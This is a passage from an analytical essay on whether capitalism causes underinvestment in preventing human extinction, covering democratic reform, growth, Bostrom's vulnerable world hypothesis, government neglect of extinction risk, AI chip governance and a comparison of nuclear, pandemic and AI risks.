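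Venkatesh concedes that politicians answer to living voters, who may be as short-sighted as investors. The mass petitions against British slavery support his more hopeful view of citizens. But the petitioners lived in a capitalist country, so altruism can influence policy without a change of system. Soviet planners let the Aral Sea shrink even though they had no shareholders to satisfy. The case for the weaker conclusion is much better, and Venkatesh calls his support for the stronger one speculative.

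### Whether reform and growth would be enough

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib defend markets that democratic governments regulate. They argue that taxes and liability for damage can make firms pay for externalities, and that elections give leaders a reason to provide public goods. Suppose a ruler has $100 billion to spend on staying in power. An autocrat who needs 1,000 supporters can give each $100 million. A democratic leader who needs 50 million votes can give each voter only $2,000, and will win more support by spending the money on a public good that each voter values at $3,000.

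Protection from extinction could be such a good, because extinction would kill today's voters too. But the leader in this example has no reason to count the value of that protection to people born later, except to the extent that voters care about them. Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because voters can remove a government when things go badly, even if they could not have predicted which policies would fail. That is a great advantage with most mistakes, but not with one that causes extinction, because no voters would remain to remove the government.

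*Ethics of the Far Future* proposes getting companies to plan further ahead instead. A corporation can outlive its shareholders, and ageing investors can sell their shares to younger ones who will be alive to collect later profits. Large funds that own part of almost every company also have reason to stop one company from harming the others. This could reduce pollution that damages other businesses. It would do less to prevent extinction, because even a fund that owned the whole economy would consider its lost profits but not the deaths of eight billion people.

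Another objection is that economic growth lets societies afford protection. Suppose a society faces a 0.2% yearly chance of extinction until its income doubles, when it can afford to remove the danger. At 1% growth, doubling takes 70 years, and the total risk is about 13%. At 2% growth, it takes 35 years, and the risk falls to 7%. But if faster growth brought dangerous inventions sooner and raised the yearly risk to 0.4%, the total would be 13% again. Venkatesh notes that modern growth produced weapons of mass destruction as well as modern medicine. Growth at present rates also cannot last. MacAskill calculated that after 10,000 years of 2% growth, the economy would have to produce ten billion billion times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

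### Small gains that add up to disaster

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether some future technology might destroy civilisation unless governments became far better at preventing it. In one of his categories, a great many people each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up to a disaster. He illustrates this with a hypothetical form of global warming in which temperatures rise by 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C, fossil fuels are more plentiful and clean energy is harder to develop.

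Bostrom then imagines an act that saves each person who does it a small share of their yearly income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's people do it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt that many. If people became altruistic enough to resist any saving below 2%, that change would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1% and 2%.

None of this depends on private ownership. Burning cheap coal saves a household money whether a company or a ministry sells the coal. Bostrom attributes the danger to three conditions: states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives, including self-interest. Capitalism may strengthen the desire for money, but Bostrom also lists power, status and convenience as motives, and people pursued those long before capitalism.

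His remedy for the imagined warming is a global authority that could compel every state to cut emissions. The authority would not need to watch everyone constantly, because emissions accumulate slowly and officials could penalise polluters afterwards. He acknowledges that a world government might come under the control of a harmful ideology, with no rival to expose its failures. His examples are hypothetical, and he leaves open whether such a technology exists.

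### Why governments underinvest too

In a May lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh examines the neglect of extinction risk. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. Ord attributes about three quarters of that risk to AI and engineered pandemics. Such estimates rest largely on judgement because there are no past human extinctions on which to base them.

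Leigh treats the risk as rising with the stock of dangerous capabilities, such as cheaper ways to make pathogens, and falling with the stock of defences, such as disease surveillance and safer laboratories. Companies can sell new capabilities, while much of the benefit of better defences goes to their rivals and to later generations. States also seek dangerous capabilities for military advantage, so profit is not the only cause of this imbalance.

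The other causes he gives apply to governments at least as much as to markets. Future people have no vote, and countries can free ride on each other's protection. The size of the risk is uncertain, so officials may underestimate it. Politicians get little credit for preventing disasters, and a voter who studied the subject closely would have almost no effect on the outcome.

Leigh's lecture also weakens the idea that indifference to future generations is the whole problem. He cites the economist Charles Jones, who calculated that spending more than 8% of national income a year to reduce the risk from AI could be worthwhile even for people who cared only about themselves. Under less alarming assumptions, the figure was 1%. If Jones is right, today's voters are neglecting their own survival, and a system that was more responsive to them might not correct this.

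### Artificial intelligence

Later in Venkatesh's Alphabet example, executives refuse to release a dangerous AI system. Investors move their money to less scrupulous firms, and the board replaces the chief executive. The successor shares these fears but releases the system, expecting a rival to release one anyway. Venkatesh compares this with Citigroup, whose chief executive, Chuck Prince, at first held back from risky mortgage investments. He came under pressure as the bank's profits fell behind its rivals', and he expanded that business from 2005, shortly before the financial crisis.

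*Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, written largely with ChatGPT under the pseudonym A. Nobody, concludes that restraint is impossible. It argues that reckless companies will always outcompete careful ones, that governments will build AI in secret, and that anyone with enough computing power could build it in a basement.

The last claim is wrong about the most capable systems, which require huge numbers of specialised chips. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* counted fewer than two dozen facilities that could make advanced AI chips, and proposed a register of who owns them. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites research that only 32 countries host the data centres needed for advanced AI. Scharre (2024) argues in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* that governments can therefore control access to the chips. In this respect AI resembles the chemicals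 covered by the ozone treaty more than it resembles fossil fuels.

The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) compares computing power with emissions, since officials can measure both. But every tonne of CO2 does about the same damage, whereas the same chips can run a weather forecast or train a dangerous AI system. Engineers also keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. If the number needed for a given ability halved every year, an AI system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years. A finished AI system is also far easier to copy than a power station.

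Rules that are easy to enforce can still be hard to pass. In 2024 California's legislature approved a bill, SB 1047, that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the largest AI models. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, large parts of the technology industry fought even this narrow measure. The governor vetoed it, though he signed a milder law the following year. Data centres are easy for inspectors to find, but their cost gives owners a strong reason to resist limits on using them.

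### Which premises carry over

| Premise | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | No, governments own the weapons | Partly, since safety adds to companies' costs | Yes, where caution costs sales or capital |
| Investment | Hardly | Hardly | Possibly, where governments rely on AI firms for growth |
| Power | Partly, through arms makers | Partly | Yes |
| Growth | No | Partly, through new technology | Partly, through new technology |
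| Rivalry | Yes | Yes, for state weapons programmes | Yes |
| Comparison | No, socialist states built them too | No, for state weapons programmes | Unproven |

Rivalry explains nuclear weapons better than profit does. Bostrom estimates that the United States and the Soviet Union could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by disarming, yet world stockpiles reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

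Capitalist governments have done better when protection was cheap and threatened nobody's business. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90% of near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. It spent a few million dollars a year on the search and reached the target by 2011. The United States paid for most of the search, although every country benefited.
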